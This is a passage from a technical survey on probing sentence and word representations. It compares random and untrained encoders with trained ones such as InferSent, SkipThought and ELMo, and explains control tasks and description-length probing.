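$$h_i = f(W^{\text{in}} e_i + W^h h_{i-1}),$$

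where both matrices are random and $f$ either does nothing or sets negative values to zero. The design requires that the influence of old inputs fade over time, which usually holds if the spectral radius of $W^h$ (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1. In a one-dimensional linear version with a weight of 0.8, a word ten steps back would contribute about a tenth as much as the current one. The network runs in both directions, and the states are then pooled.

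The scale of the random weights strongly affects how well some of these encoders perform. Wieting and Kiela tried six initialisation schemes. The random projection's scores hardly changed, but the random LSTM's score on SICK entailment ranged from 69.2% with weights from a standard normal distribution to 83.5% with an initialisation designed for deep networks. A weak random baseline may therefore just be the result of a poor initialisation.

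### The comparison with trained encoders

Wieting and Kiela compared their encoders with two well-known trained ones, InferSent and SkipThought. InferSent is a bidirectional LSTM with max-pooling, trained on NLI labels. SkipThought, the only one of the two that counts as pretrained, is a recurrent encoder trained on unlabelled books to predict the sentences before and after the current one. Its training took about a month.

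The ten tasks include sentiment, question type, paraphrase, entailment and the similarity of two sentences. Eight use accuracy, and the two similarity tasks use the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. Nearly all the encoders had 4,096 dimensions, and a wider representation gives a linear probe more parameters to fit. Wieting and Kiela argue that the proper baseline for a 4,096-dimensional encoder is a random encoder of the same width, with the same word vectors and probe, rather than a 300-dimensional average of word vectors.

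These are the scores on SICK entailment, including a second comparison at six times the width:

| Encoder | 4,096 dimensions | 24,576 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled GloVe vectors (300 dimensions) | 78.7 | – |
| Random LSTM | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| Random projection | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Echo state network | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| SkipThought (4,800 dimensions at first) | 79.5 | 81.3 |
| InferSent, trained by Wieting and Kiela | 84.1 | 85.9 |

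InferSent beat the best random encoder by only one point, although it had been trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs with the same labels that the probe had to predict. SkipThought scored below all three random encoders. That comparison isn't quite fair because its word vectors were older than GloVe, and Wieting and Kiela expected it to do better with newer ones. But Conneau and colleagues gave their next-sentence encoders the same word vectors as the untrained ones, and next-sentence training still did not improve the max-pooled LSTM on this task.

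Averaged across the ten tasks, InferSent scored 1.7 points above the best random encoder, and SkipThought scored 0.4 points below it. "Best" here means the highest scorer of the three on each task, which slightly favours the random encoders. The echo state network usually scored highest of the three, perhaps because it had more settings to tune. Using one fixed setting for all the classification tasks made little difference, but on SICK entailment it lowered the echo state network's score from 83.1% to 82.4%.

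The lead on entailment also depends on the version of InferSent. The released version with fastText vectors scored 86.3%, which would make the gap 3.2 points. Wieting and Kiela used their own version for the main comparison because it has the same GloVe vectors as the random encoders. That is the right choice for isolating the encoder's effect, though the version's score comes from a single training run. The random scores are averages over five draws, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 on this task, so a one-point lead is small but probably real.

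To compare the encoders at a larger size, Wieting and Kiela used a random projection to expand the trained vectors to 24,576 dimensions. In their results, the best random encoder then led InferSent by about 0.6 points on average. Much of this lead comes from one similarity task, on which the expansion reduced InferSent's score from 88.5 to 79.5. When InferSent stays at its original 4,096 dimensions and only the random encoders are widened, InferSent leads by about 0.6 points. Either way, widening the random encoders removed most of the advantage that training had given InferSent.

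### Why random coordinates help

Wieting and Kiela designed their encoders around Cover's theorem, which counts how many ways a linear boundary can divide a set of points. Suppose there are $p$ points in $N$ dimensions and the boundary must pass through the origin. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation of the number of labellings into two classes that such a boundary can realise:

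$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

The points have to be in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. The proof adds one point at a time. Every labelling that was separable before remains separable with the new point in at least one of the two classes. If a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, and that labelling gives rise to two. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(p,N-1)$ such cases, and

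$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1).$$

Repeating this step down to a single point gives the sum.

There are 16 ways to label the four corners of a square with two classes. A line separating the classes need not pass through the origin, so we give every point a third coordinate fixed at 1. With $N=3$, the number of labellings that a line can separate is $2(1+3+3) = 14$. Two of these put all the corners in one class, eight single out one corner, and four separate one side of the square from the opposite side. The two missing labellings, exclusive-or and its complement, put diagonally opposite corners in the same class. If we add another coordinate so that the corners no longer lie in one plane, $N$ becomes 4 and the count is $2(1+3+3+1) = 16$, so a linear probe can produce every labelling.

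The new coordinate has to be a nonlinear function of the old ones, since a weighted sum would leave the corners in one plane. Likewise, if the random projection only multiplies the word vectors by $W$ and averages them, the result is $W$ times the average word vector, and a linear probe on 4,096 such coordinates can only draw boundaries that it could already draw on the original 300. Any new boundaries must come from taking the maximum instead of the average, from setting negative values to zero, or, in sentence-pair tasks, from products of the two vectors.

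Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, shows that a linear classifier with $N$ weights has a natural capacity of $2N$ examples. Exactly half of all labellings of $2N$ examples are linearly separable, and when $N$ is large, this share drops quickly from nearly all to nearly none around that point. A linear probe on 300 coordinates has 301 weights, including the offset, so its capacity is 602 examples. The capacity is 8,194 examples on 4,096 coordinates and 49,154 on 24,576. A wide random encoder therefore lets a probe fit even arbitrary labels on a fairly large training set.

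A classifier that fits the training examples may still get new ones wrong, a problem Cover's report analyses separately. A new point is ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training labels put it in one class and others put it in the other. This happens exactly when a separating boundary can pass through the point, so the share of separable labellings that leave it ambiguous is $C(p,N-1)/C(p,N)$. For the four corners in the plane, that is $8/14$, or 57%. The extra coordinate makes every labelling separable but raises the ambiguous share to $14/16$, or 87.5%, so the training labels are less informative about a fifth point.

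Real tasks are easier than this calculation implies, because it treats all separable labellings as equally likely. Cover explicitly left out the tendency of examples from the same category to cluster. In sentiment data, sentences containing "awful" and "dreadful" tend to share a label, and GloVe gives the two words similar vectors, so a boundary learned from one word is likely to work for the other. Cover's theorem explains how a random encoder gives the probe more boundaries to choose from, but the probe's success on new sentences depends on structure already in the words and their vectors.

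### What the random vectors carry

Wieting and Kiela also ran the ten linguistic probing tasks from Conneau and colleagues. Six of them are two-way choices on which guessing scores 50%:

| Task | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Number of subject | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
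| Number of object | 79.3 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Two clauses inverted | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| One word replaced | 49.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

On the tense and number tasks, which can usually be solved from individual words, the best random encoder for each task scores within a point of InferSent. Even the random projection, which can't represent word order, does well.

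In the other three tasks, the probe must detect whether a sentence has been altered. For example, "What you are doing out there?" has two words swapped, and "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories" has its clauses in the wrong order. The random projection scores at or near chance on these tasks. The random recurrent encoders do better, since their states depend on word order, but they score below SkipThought. The best random encoder achieves 91% of SkipThought's improvement over guessing on tense, compared with 66% on swapped words and 69% on inverted clauses.

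Training on unlabelled text seems to have made word order easier to extract from SkipThought, even though it didn't help with SICK entailment. Part of SkipThought's lead may come from the data, because its training text and the probing sentences were both taken from books. InferSent, by contrast, did best on entailment but was worse than the untrained echo state network at detecting swapped words. Training makes some information easier to extract at the expense of other information, depending on what the training task rewards.

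In an extreme case, the task of naming which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, the random projection scored 97.1%, InferSent 93.5% and SkipThought 79.9%. Conneau and colleagues had found that, across more than 40 sets of sentence vectors, scores on this task correlated positively with scores on all their practical tasks, including SICK entailment. An encoder that only preserves the words therefore has an advantage on these benchmarks.

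The two papers disagree sharply about the task in the last row of the table, in which a random noun or verb replaces the original, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original word was "ploy". Conneau and colleagues reported 73.3% for their untrained max-pooled LSTM and took this as a sign that the architecture has useful biases beyond a sense of word position. Wieting and Kiela got 49.7%, which is chance.

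Neither paper explains the difference, but padding is a plausible cause. Software usually processes sentences in batches and pads them with zeros to a common length. If max-pooling includes the padding, any coordinate that was negative throughout a padded sentence becomes zero. Wieting and Kiela found that this could leak the label, because the standard evaluation code sorted sentences by length and the affected sentences then fell mostly into one class. On one sentiment dataset, the leak raised an untrained LSTM's score from 77.2% to 81.7%. In Conneau and colleagues' results, only max-pooled encoders score around 73% on the replaced-word task, and most of the max-pooled LSTMs do so whatever their training. This pattern looks more like an artefact than knowledge of meaning, though nobody has shown that padding caused it.

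### Is the power in the word vectors?

Wieting and Kiela conclude that most of the power of the language systems of their day came from good word embeddings, not better encoders. Their strongest evidence is that trained encoders scored only slightly higher than random ones. In an appendix, they tested the conclusion more directly by replacing the GloVe vectors with random ones, so that everything below the probe was random. The best score fell by an average of 5.4 points per task, about three times InferSent's average lead over the random encoders.

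The tasks behind this average differ widely. On the two main sentiment datasets, replacing GloVe with random word vectors lowered scores by 8.6 and 9.3 points, which supports the conclusion well. On SICK entailment, the drop was only 1.4 points. A random encoder on random word vectors scored 82.1%, compared with 83.5% for the best random encoder on GloVe and 84.1% for InferSent. The fully random network therefore achieved about 93% of InferSent's improvement over guessing, so training the word vectors or the encoder added little on this task.

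Wieting and Kiela suggest a reason. When a task compares two sentences, a word the probe never met in training can still be useful if it appears in both, since even a random vector matches itself. A second shortcut is checking for explicit negation words, which gives good accuracy on SICK according to earlier work cited by Conneau and colleagues. The high random baseline for entailment therefore probably reflects the dataset more than GloVe. A probe can score above 80% on SICK by tracking which words the sentences share and whether one of them contains "not", so pretraining has little room to improve the score.

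Even in 2018 the comparison didn't include the strongest encoders. Conneau and colleagues' collected results include a multi-task encoder that scored 87.4% on SICK entailment, over four points above the echo state network. Wieting and Kiela left it out because it didn't use pretrained word embeddings, so they couldn't have held the word vectors fixed.

This problem is greater for current language models, and the small gaps found in 2019 can't replace a comparison between such a model and a randomly initialised version of the same model. InferSent and SkipThought are small recurrent networks from before the transformer era, and each compresses a sentence into one vector. A current model learns its word embeddings together with dozens of layers, from far more text, and computes a separate vector for every word piece in context.

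## Untrained LSTMs on part-of-speech and grammar tags

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed an LSTM's state at each word for that word's grammatical role, whereas probes on a pooled sentence vector can test only properties of whole sentences. They compared LSTMs trained on four different tasks with an untrained LSTM whose word embeddings were also random. A trained LSTM's advantage over the untrained one therefore includes whatever training added to the embeddings.

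### One architecture, four training tasks

The four tasks were language modelling, English-to-German translation, skip-thought (generating a neighbouring sentence) and autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence). For language modelling, Zhang and Bowman trained one network to predict the next word and another to predict the previous word, then joined their states. They also trained a larger forward-only language model. Nearly all the networks had two layers and 1,000-dimensional states, with 500 dimensions for each reading direction.

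Earlier comparisons of pretraining tasks often used different training text for each task. Zhang and Bowman took all their sentences from the same collection of news data and trained models on every task with sets of 1 million and 5 million sentences. For the three tasks that don't need translations, they also used sets of 15 million and 63 million. For the untrained control, they drew every weight uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 and set the biases to zero.

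The probe took the state at one word and had a single hidden layer of 1,000 units. Its first task was part of speech, with 45 possible tags, on *Wall Street Journal* articles. The second was supertagging in combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), a theory in which a word's tag specifies what phrases the word combines with. In the sentence "Soon she was running the office", the supertag of "running" is

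$$(S\backslash NP)/NP.$$

The part after the forward slash means that "running" takes a noun phrase to its right, here "the office". It then takes another noun phrase to its left, the subject, to form a sentence ($S$). Without "the office", the supertag would be $S\backslash NP$, but the part of speech would be the same. There are 1,327 supertags, and the full sequence of them for a sentence allows only a few parses.

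As a baseline, Zhang and Bowman gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data. This scored 89.9% on part of speech but only 71.6% on supertags, which depend much more on the surrounding words.

### The same probes with less data

Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences. For part of speech, that is roughly 40,000, 4,000 and 400 sentences, based on the sizes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The table gives the accuracy at each network's best layer, which may be the embedding layer. "Language model" means the best bidirectional language model.

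| Task | Probe's data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Language model | Lead over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 | 3.2 |
| | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| | 1% | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 | 15.3 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 21.9 |

With all the labelled data, the untrained network was only about 3 points behind the best language model on part of speech and 8 behind on supertags. It beat every autoencoder on both tasks, and on supertags it also beat the forward-only language model, which scored 84.9% after training on 63 million sentences. The forward model processes "running" before "the office", so it can only predict whether the verb has an object. The untrained network processes the sentence in both directions, and with enough labelled data this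 helped slightly more than all the forward model's training.

With 1% of the data, the untrained network fell below every trained one, and the forward-only model now beat it by 14 points on supertags. The untrained network also fell below the most-frequent-tag baseline, but on supertags the gap was only 0.3 points for one random initialisation and 1.4 for the other.

The probe fell below the baseline because it couldn't learn to use word identity from 400 sentences. The random embeddings weren't missing any information the baseline had, since the baseline needs only the identity of each word and the embeddings provide that exactly. Voita and Titov later used description length to measure this dependence on data.

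The embeddings account for much of the trained model's lead on part of speech. With all the data, trained and random embeddings gave nearly the same accuracy, about 90%, because the probe had seen most words often enough to learn their tags individually. With 1% of the data, the best trained embeddings scored 89.7% and the random ones at most 79.5%, so about 10 points of the 15-point lead came from the embeddings, before the network added any context. On supertags, the embeddings differed by only about 8 points, and most of the 22-point lead came from the layers above.

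With 1% of the data, the first LSTM layer raised part-of-speech accuracy from 89.7% to 94.8% in the language model but lowered it from about 79% to 74.5% in the untrained network. With all the data, the untrained layer raised accuracy from 90% to almost 94%. This layer randomly mixes in information from neighbouring words, which helps a probe with many training examples but hinders one with few.

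### How a probe can memorise its way to a tag

Zhang and Bowman suggested that the probe recovers the identities of the neighbouring words from the untrained state, and then memorises which configurations of words go with which tags. Their initialisation makes it fairly easy to see why the identities survive. An LSTM updates its memory $c_t$ at word $t$ by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t,$$

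where $g_t$ is the new content, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ set how much old and new content to keep. Each gate applies a sigmoid function to a weighted sum of its inputs. With small random weights and zero biases, that sum is close to zero and the gate is close to one half. The new content is roughly $We_t$, a random projection of the word's embedding $e_t$. Leaving out a smaller contribution from the previous state, the memory in the first layer is about

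$$c_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}We_t + \tfrac{1}{4}We_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{8}We_{t-2} + \dots$$

An untrained LSTM retains information about recent words, with less about those further back, and its backward-reading part does the same for the words to the right.

The word "run" is a verb in "They run the office" and a noun in "The run ended." In the first sentence, the state at "run" contains a strong trace of "run" and weaker traces of "they" and "the" on either side. The 40,000 sentences used to train a probe contain many examples of words after "they" and after "the". From these, the probe can learn that the arbitrary pattern "they" leaves in the next word's state goes with verbs and the pattern "the" leaves goes with nouns, even if nothing in the vectors marks "they" as a pronoun.

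Now suppose the probe is trained on 400 sentences, and "they" comes before a verb in some of them but "we" never does. What the probe learns about "they" doesn't help it with "We run the office", because the random vectors for the two words are unrelated. A language model has to predict similar continuations after both words, so training tends to give them similar vectors, and an example with "they" also helps the probe with "we".

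*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measured how memorising words affects part-of-speech probes of a Czech-to-English translation model. It compared a probe's accuracy on words from its training sentences with its accuracy on comparable words absent from them. For a linear probe on the model's word embeddings, the difference was 24 points with 50 training sentences and 5 points with 30,000. On the contextual states, it never exceeded 5 points. The model was trained, so the paper doesn't test the random baseline, but it does show that a probe relying on memorised words does particularly badly on new words when its training set is small.

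### Recovering the neighbouring words

To test their explanation directly, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of steps away. For example, with a shift of two to the left, a probe given the state at "NLP" in "I love NLP" should output "I". The possible answers were about 1,000 medium-frequency words.

Every trained LSTM did worse on this task than the untrained ones. In both kinds of network, the first layer was better for a word's immediate neighbours and the second tended to be better for more distant ones. Untrained networks with up to four layers showed the same pattern, so stacking recurrent layers appears to produce it even without training.

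The untrained network was the best at recovering neighbouring words but a worse tagger than the language models, so the language models' states must have given the probe more than the identities of those words. Zhang and Bowman concluded that these states capture real syntactic features. Two networks can therefore have part-of-speech scores within 3 points of each other for quite different reasons. A probe on the untrained network has to build the categories from word identities, while the language model's states already encode much of the category information.

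The test omits very common words such as "the", because its candidate words all occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the *Wall Street Journal* data. Very common words are often the most helpful neighbours for choosing a tag, and a trained network might preserve them better than it preserves the tested words.

### How much word identity survives pretraining

Pretrained representations still contain some information about the neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, repeated the test on BERT and ELMo with a vocabulary of 8,282 words. From BERT's vector for a word, their probe correctly identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time, each at the best layer. With ELMo, it reached about 44% in both directions. Scores from the models' context-free embeddings were about 6% to 12%.

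They had no untrained BERT or ELMo for comparison, so these results don't overturn the ranking that Zhang and Bowman found. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) also suggests that contextual vectors represent relevant features of the surrounding words more strongly than the words' identities. Pretraining seems to make vectors represent categories more strongly relative to identities, while keeping a good deal of information about identity.

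Kunz and Kuhlmann use their result to propose the "context-only hypothesis", that a probe succeeds using only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that comparison with a random baseline can't rule this out, because a pretrained network might beat a random one by compressing the same context into a more convenient form, without representing any grammatical structure.

They also doubt that small training sets settle the question. When they probed BERT for the type of grammatical relation between two words, its context-free embeddings beat its sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples. If the contextual layer encoded the relation more directly, its advantage should be greatest with the least data. In ELMo, joining the word embedding to a copy of itself, to match the width of the contextual layer, put the embedding ahead until the probe had about 2,000 examples.

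Differences between the experiments make these findings easier to reconcile with the LSTM results. Kunz and Kuhlmann compared two layers of one pretrained network, so even their weaker baseline benefited from trained embeddings. Zhang and Bowman's smallest part-of-speech set, at 400 sentences, contains over 9,000 labelled words, far more than BERT's sixth layer needed to outperform that baseline. Zhang and Bowman's trained and untrained states also had the same width.

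The context-only hypothesis is a good objection to the claim that a network represents parts of speech as linguists define them, but a much weaker one to the claim that pretraining makes the tags easier to extract. Even if the language model's states are only a convenient compression of the context, they let a probe reach 94.8% from 400 sentences. Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves accept conclusions about how easily a probe learns a task.

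### Taking out the words a probe can memorise

Another way to test the memorisation account is to keep all the probe's training data and change the test set. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found that a probe could tag 97% of the test words in a standard part-of-speech dataset by looking them up, because they appeared in the training data with a single label. With a one-hidden-layer probe, removing those words from the test set lowered scores from about 97% to 84% for pretrained BERT and from about 83% to 49% for a randomly initialised copy. The gap grew from 14 points to 35, as one would expect if the random network's score depended heavily on memorised words. However, the remaining 3% are unusual words, so the larger gap doesn't describe ordinary text.

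The choice of probe mattered much more for the random network. On the same difficult words, replacing the hidden-layer probe with a linear one lowered pretrained BERT's score by only 1 point but cut random BERT's from 49% to 25%. Zhang and Bowman used only probes with a large hidden layer, which may have inflated their untrained LSTM's scores.

However, the gap under a linear probe can be small if the random network keeps trained embeddings. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors reached 96.3% on part of speech, against 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two layers. The control tasks showed that probes on the untrained network relied more on word identity. The gap was wider on a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, where the untrained network scored 79.9% and ELMo's layers scored 89.7% and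 84.5%.

The original experiment covers one recurrent architecture and English news. The language models were also trained on news, so some of their advantage may come from training on the same genre. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) likewise reports considerably lower accuracy for an untrained BERT, a transformer, than for the pretrained model. But when *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared part-of-speech probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly initialised copies, only BERT's middle layers did statistically better.

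## Measuring the effort a probe needs instead of its accuracy

A small neural probe tags 97.8% of words with the right part of speech when it uses ELMo's first layer, and 95.7% when it uses a copy of ELMo whose layers above the word embeddings are random. Voita and Titov attribute such narrow gaps to the use of accuracy, which measures how well the probe does in the end but not how much labelled data or how large a probe that took. Zhang and Bowman had widened a similar gap by cutting the labelled data, but the size of the gap then depends on how much data the researcher removes.

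### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn without any help from linguistic structure. For their part-of-speech control task, they gave every word type one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might be an adverb everywhere. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag, so the best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. In a second control task, for finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, they randomly gave each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last.

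A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are results for part of speech on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so nearly all its extra capacity went unused on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably help. On the dependency task, a hidden layer raised real accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3% but lowered selectivity from 6.6 to −0.7.

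Selectivity can distinguish two networks on which a probe is almost equally accurate. A linear probe does about equally well on ELMo's second layer and on the untrained LSTM over ELMo's word embeddings, but its selectivity is 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. Word identity is harder to extract from ELMo's second layer, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on that layer must be using other information. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because high accuracy on the control task shows that a probe could have memorised the words, not that it did so on the real task.

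### Sending the labels in blocks

Voita and Titov treat probing as a communication problem. Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives that label. That is 0.07 bits for a probability of 0.95 and 4.3 bits for a probability of 0.05. Without a probe, sending a label takes $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels.

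Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the description length must also include the cost of getting it to him. The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its random seed and the training procedure. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels at the full price of $\log_2 K$ bits each. Both then train a probe on those labels and, because they follow the same procedure, get identical probes. Alice uses this probe to encode the labels up to number $t_2$, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all $n$ labels. The total is

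$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels and $t_S = n$. Voita and Titov made the first block 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total each time. No one has to transmit anything in practice, since a researcher can add up the probes' losses on successive blocks.

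Suppose, in an invented example, that 1,600 sentences are equally likely to be in the past or the present tense, and that probes on networks A and B both reach 95% accuracy when trained on all of them. To keep the sums simple, let a probe that is right 90% of the time always give its chosen label a probability of 0.9. Its average cost is then

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits per label.}$$

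| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Accuracy, A | Bits, A | Accuracy, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 95% | 57 | 70% | 176 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 95% | 115 | 80% | 289 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 95% | 229 | 90% | 375 |
| Total | | | 548 | | 1,037 |

The final accuracies are equal, but B's labels cost nearly twice as many bits because its probe needed more examples to become accurate.

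If Bob had the final probe from the start, sending all 1,600 labels would take about 458 bits with either network. The online code takes 90 bits more than this for A and 579 more for B, and Voita and Titov interpret the excess as the bits needed to describe the probe itself. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) later strengthened this interpretation by proving that the excess is, up to a correction term, an upper bound on a description length of the trained parameters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the online code also needs no separate penalty for complexity. This is an advantage for neural networks because their number of parameters is a poor guide to their effective complexity.

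The variational code, Voita and Titov's other method, sends the probe explicitly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and training finds a distribution $\beta$ over weights that minimises

$$\text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\Big].$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe, and the second is the number needed to send the labels. A weight that can vary a lot without harming the predictions needs little precision, so it takes few bits to send. With the prior that Voita and Titov chose, training also removes units that take more bits to send than they save on the labels. This code shows the probe's size, but it requires a Bayesian probe, whereas the online code works with an ordinary one.

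### Real tags against random tags

Voita and Titov first applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. The online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, and the variational code took 85 and 470 kilobits, respectively.

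On ELMo's word embeddings, accuracy was lower for the real tags (93.7%) than for the random ones (96.3%). The embeddings identify each word but contain no context, so a lookup table is ideal for the random tags but can't fully predict the real ones. The online code was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones.

For first-layer representations, the variational method also pruned the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The codes for random tags are long partly because of the task itself, since no representation can predict the random tag of a word the probe hasn't seen, and Alice must use bits to send the tag of each new word.

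Code length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the probe's settings. Across ten combinations of depth and width, the online code for the real tags on the first layer stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits. On the word embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but the code was always shorter for the real tags. However, all ten probes had at least one hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't show that a linear probe would give similar lengths.

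### ELMo against a copy with random layers

Voita and Titov used edge probing, a set of tasks from Tenney and colleagues, for the comparison with a random network. The probe receives the vectors for only one or two marked stretches of a sentence and has to label them. For example, given "pushed" and "Mary" from "Mary pushed John", it should label Mary as the one who pushes. Any information the probe has about the rest of the sentence must come from those vectors.

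Voita and Titov used seven of the tasks. Besides part of speech, the probe had to identify:

- the type of a phrase, such as a noun phrase (constituents)
- the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject (dependencies)
- the type of a named entity, such as a person or an organisation
- a phrase's role in an event, as in the example with Mary (semantic roles)
- whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference)
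- how two nouns are related, for example as cause and effect (relations)

The random copy has random orthonormal layers on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, so the gap between the two networks measures only what training added to the upper layers. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then the online code length in kilobits.

| Task | Word embeddings | Random layer 1 | Random layer 2 | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
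|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 462 | 95.7 / 294 | 95.7 / 294 | 97.8 / 192 | 97.5 / 216 |
| Constituents | 75.9 / 1,149 | 77.6 / 1,081 | 77.6 / 1,074 | 86.4 / 570 | 85.1 / 680 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 / 175 | 90.3 / 106 | 90.4 / 106 | 94.0 / 74 | 92.8 / 82 |
| Entities | 92.3 / 40 | 93.5 / 35 | 93.6 / 35 | 95.0 / 27 | 95.3 / 26 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 / 381 | 84.4 / 365 | 84.5 / 363 | 91.9 / 212 | 90.2 / 245 |
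| Coreference | 89.9 / 60 | 90.7 / 65 | 90.4 / 65 | 92.9 / 51 | 92.2 / 55 |
| Relations | 55.8 / 15.9 | 69.1 / 11.8 | 68.9 / 11.7 | 75.2 / 8.8 | 77.0 / 8.6 |

On every task, the online code is shorter for ELMo than for the random copy. On the first layer, the random copy's code is from 27% (coreference) to 90% (constituents) longer. The variational code gives the same ranking except for coreference on the second layer, where the code is 56.8 kilobits for ELMo and 54.3 for the random copy.

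Part of the contrast between accuracy and code length is only a matter of scale. On part of speech, accuracies of 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% for the random copy look close, but the error rates are 2.2% and 4.3%. The probe makes nearly twice as many errors on the random copy, while the code is only 1.5 times as long. The ratio between the error rates is larger than the ratio between the code lengths on four of the seven tasks, including this one. The part-of-speech probe also does not need to be much larger for the random copy. After pruning, its two inner layers had 50 and 228 units for the random copy and 42 and 172 for ELMo, a much smaller difference than between real and random tags.

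Code length adds more to what accuracy shows when the word embeddings are the point of comparison. On semantic roles, the random first layer achieves 31% of ELMo's gain in accuracy over the embeddings but only 9% of its saving in bits. The probe needs so many examples to benefit from the random layer that the total code length hardly falls. On coreference, the random layer raises accuracy slightly but makes the code longer than it is with the embeddings alone.

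Voita and Titov conclude that context helps the random model at most half as much as the trained one. For the first layer and the online code, this is true if one measures the compression ratio, which is the code length without a probe divided by the length with one. On part of speech, that ratio rises from 24.5 for the embeddings to 38.5 for the random layer and 58.8 for ELMo. But measured by code length, the random layer saves 168 kilobits over the embeddings and ELMo saves 270, so the random layer achieves 62% of ELMo's saving. Anyone reporting the share of the gain due to training therefore has to specify which measure they used.

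Tenney and colleagues attributed over 70% of ELMo's overall gain over the embeddings to its learned weights. The average share is only about half in Voita and Titov's accuracy figures for the first layer. Tenney and colleagues covered more tasks, scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall, and let the probe mix ELMo's layers. They also found that the random network's performance on dependencies fell rapidly as the two words moved apart. ELMo's score was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, so training seems to have helped especially with relations at a distance.

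### What the representation adds to the word

Subtracting the embeddings' score from the network's can also mislead, because the difference can be negative even when the network's representation supplies the information that the embeddings lack. For example, a representation might mark the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run", and contain nothing about the others. Since most words have one usual tag, a probe on this representation alone could score below a probe on word embeddings.

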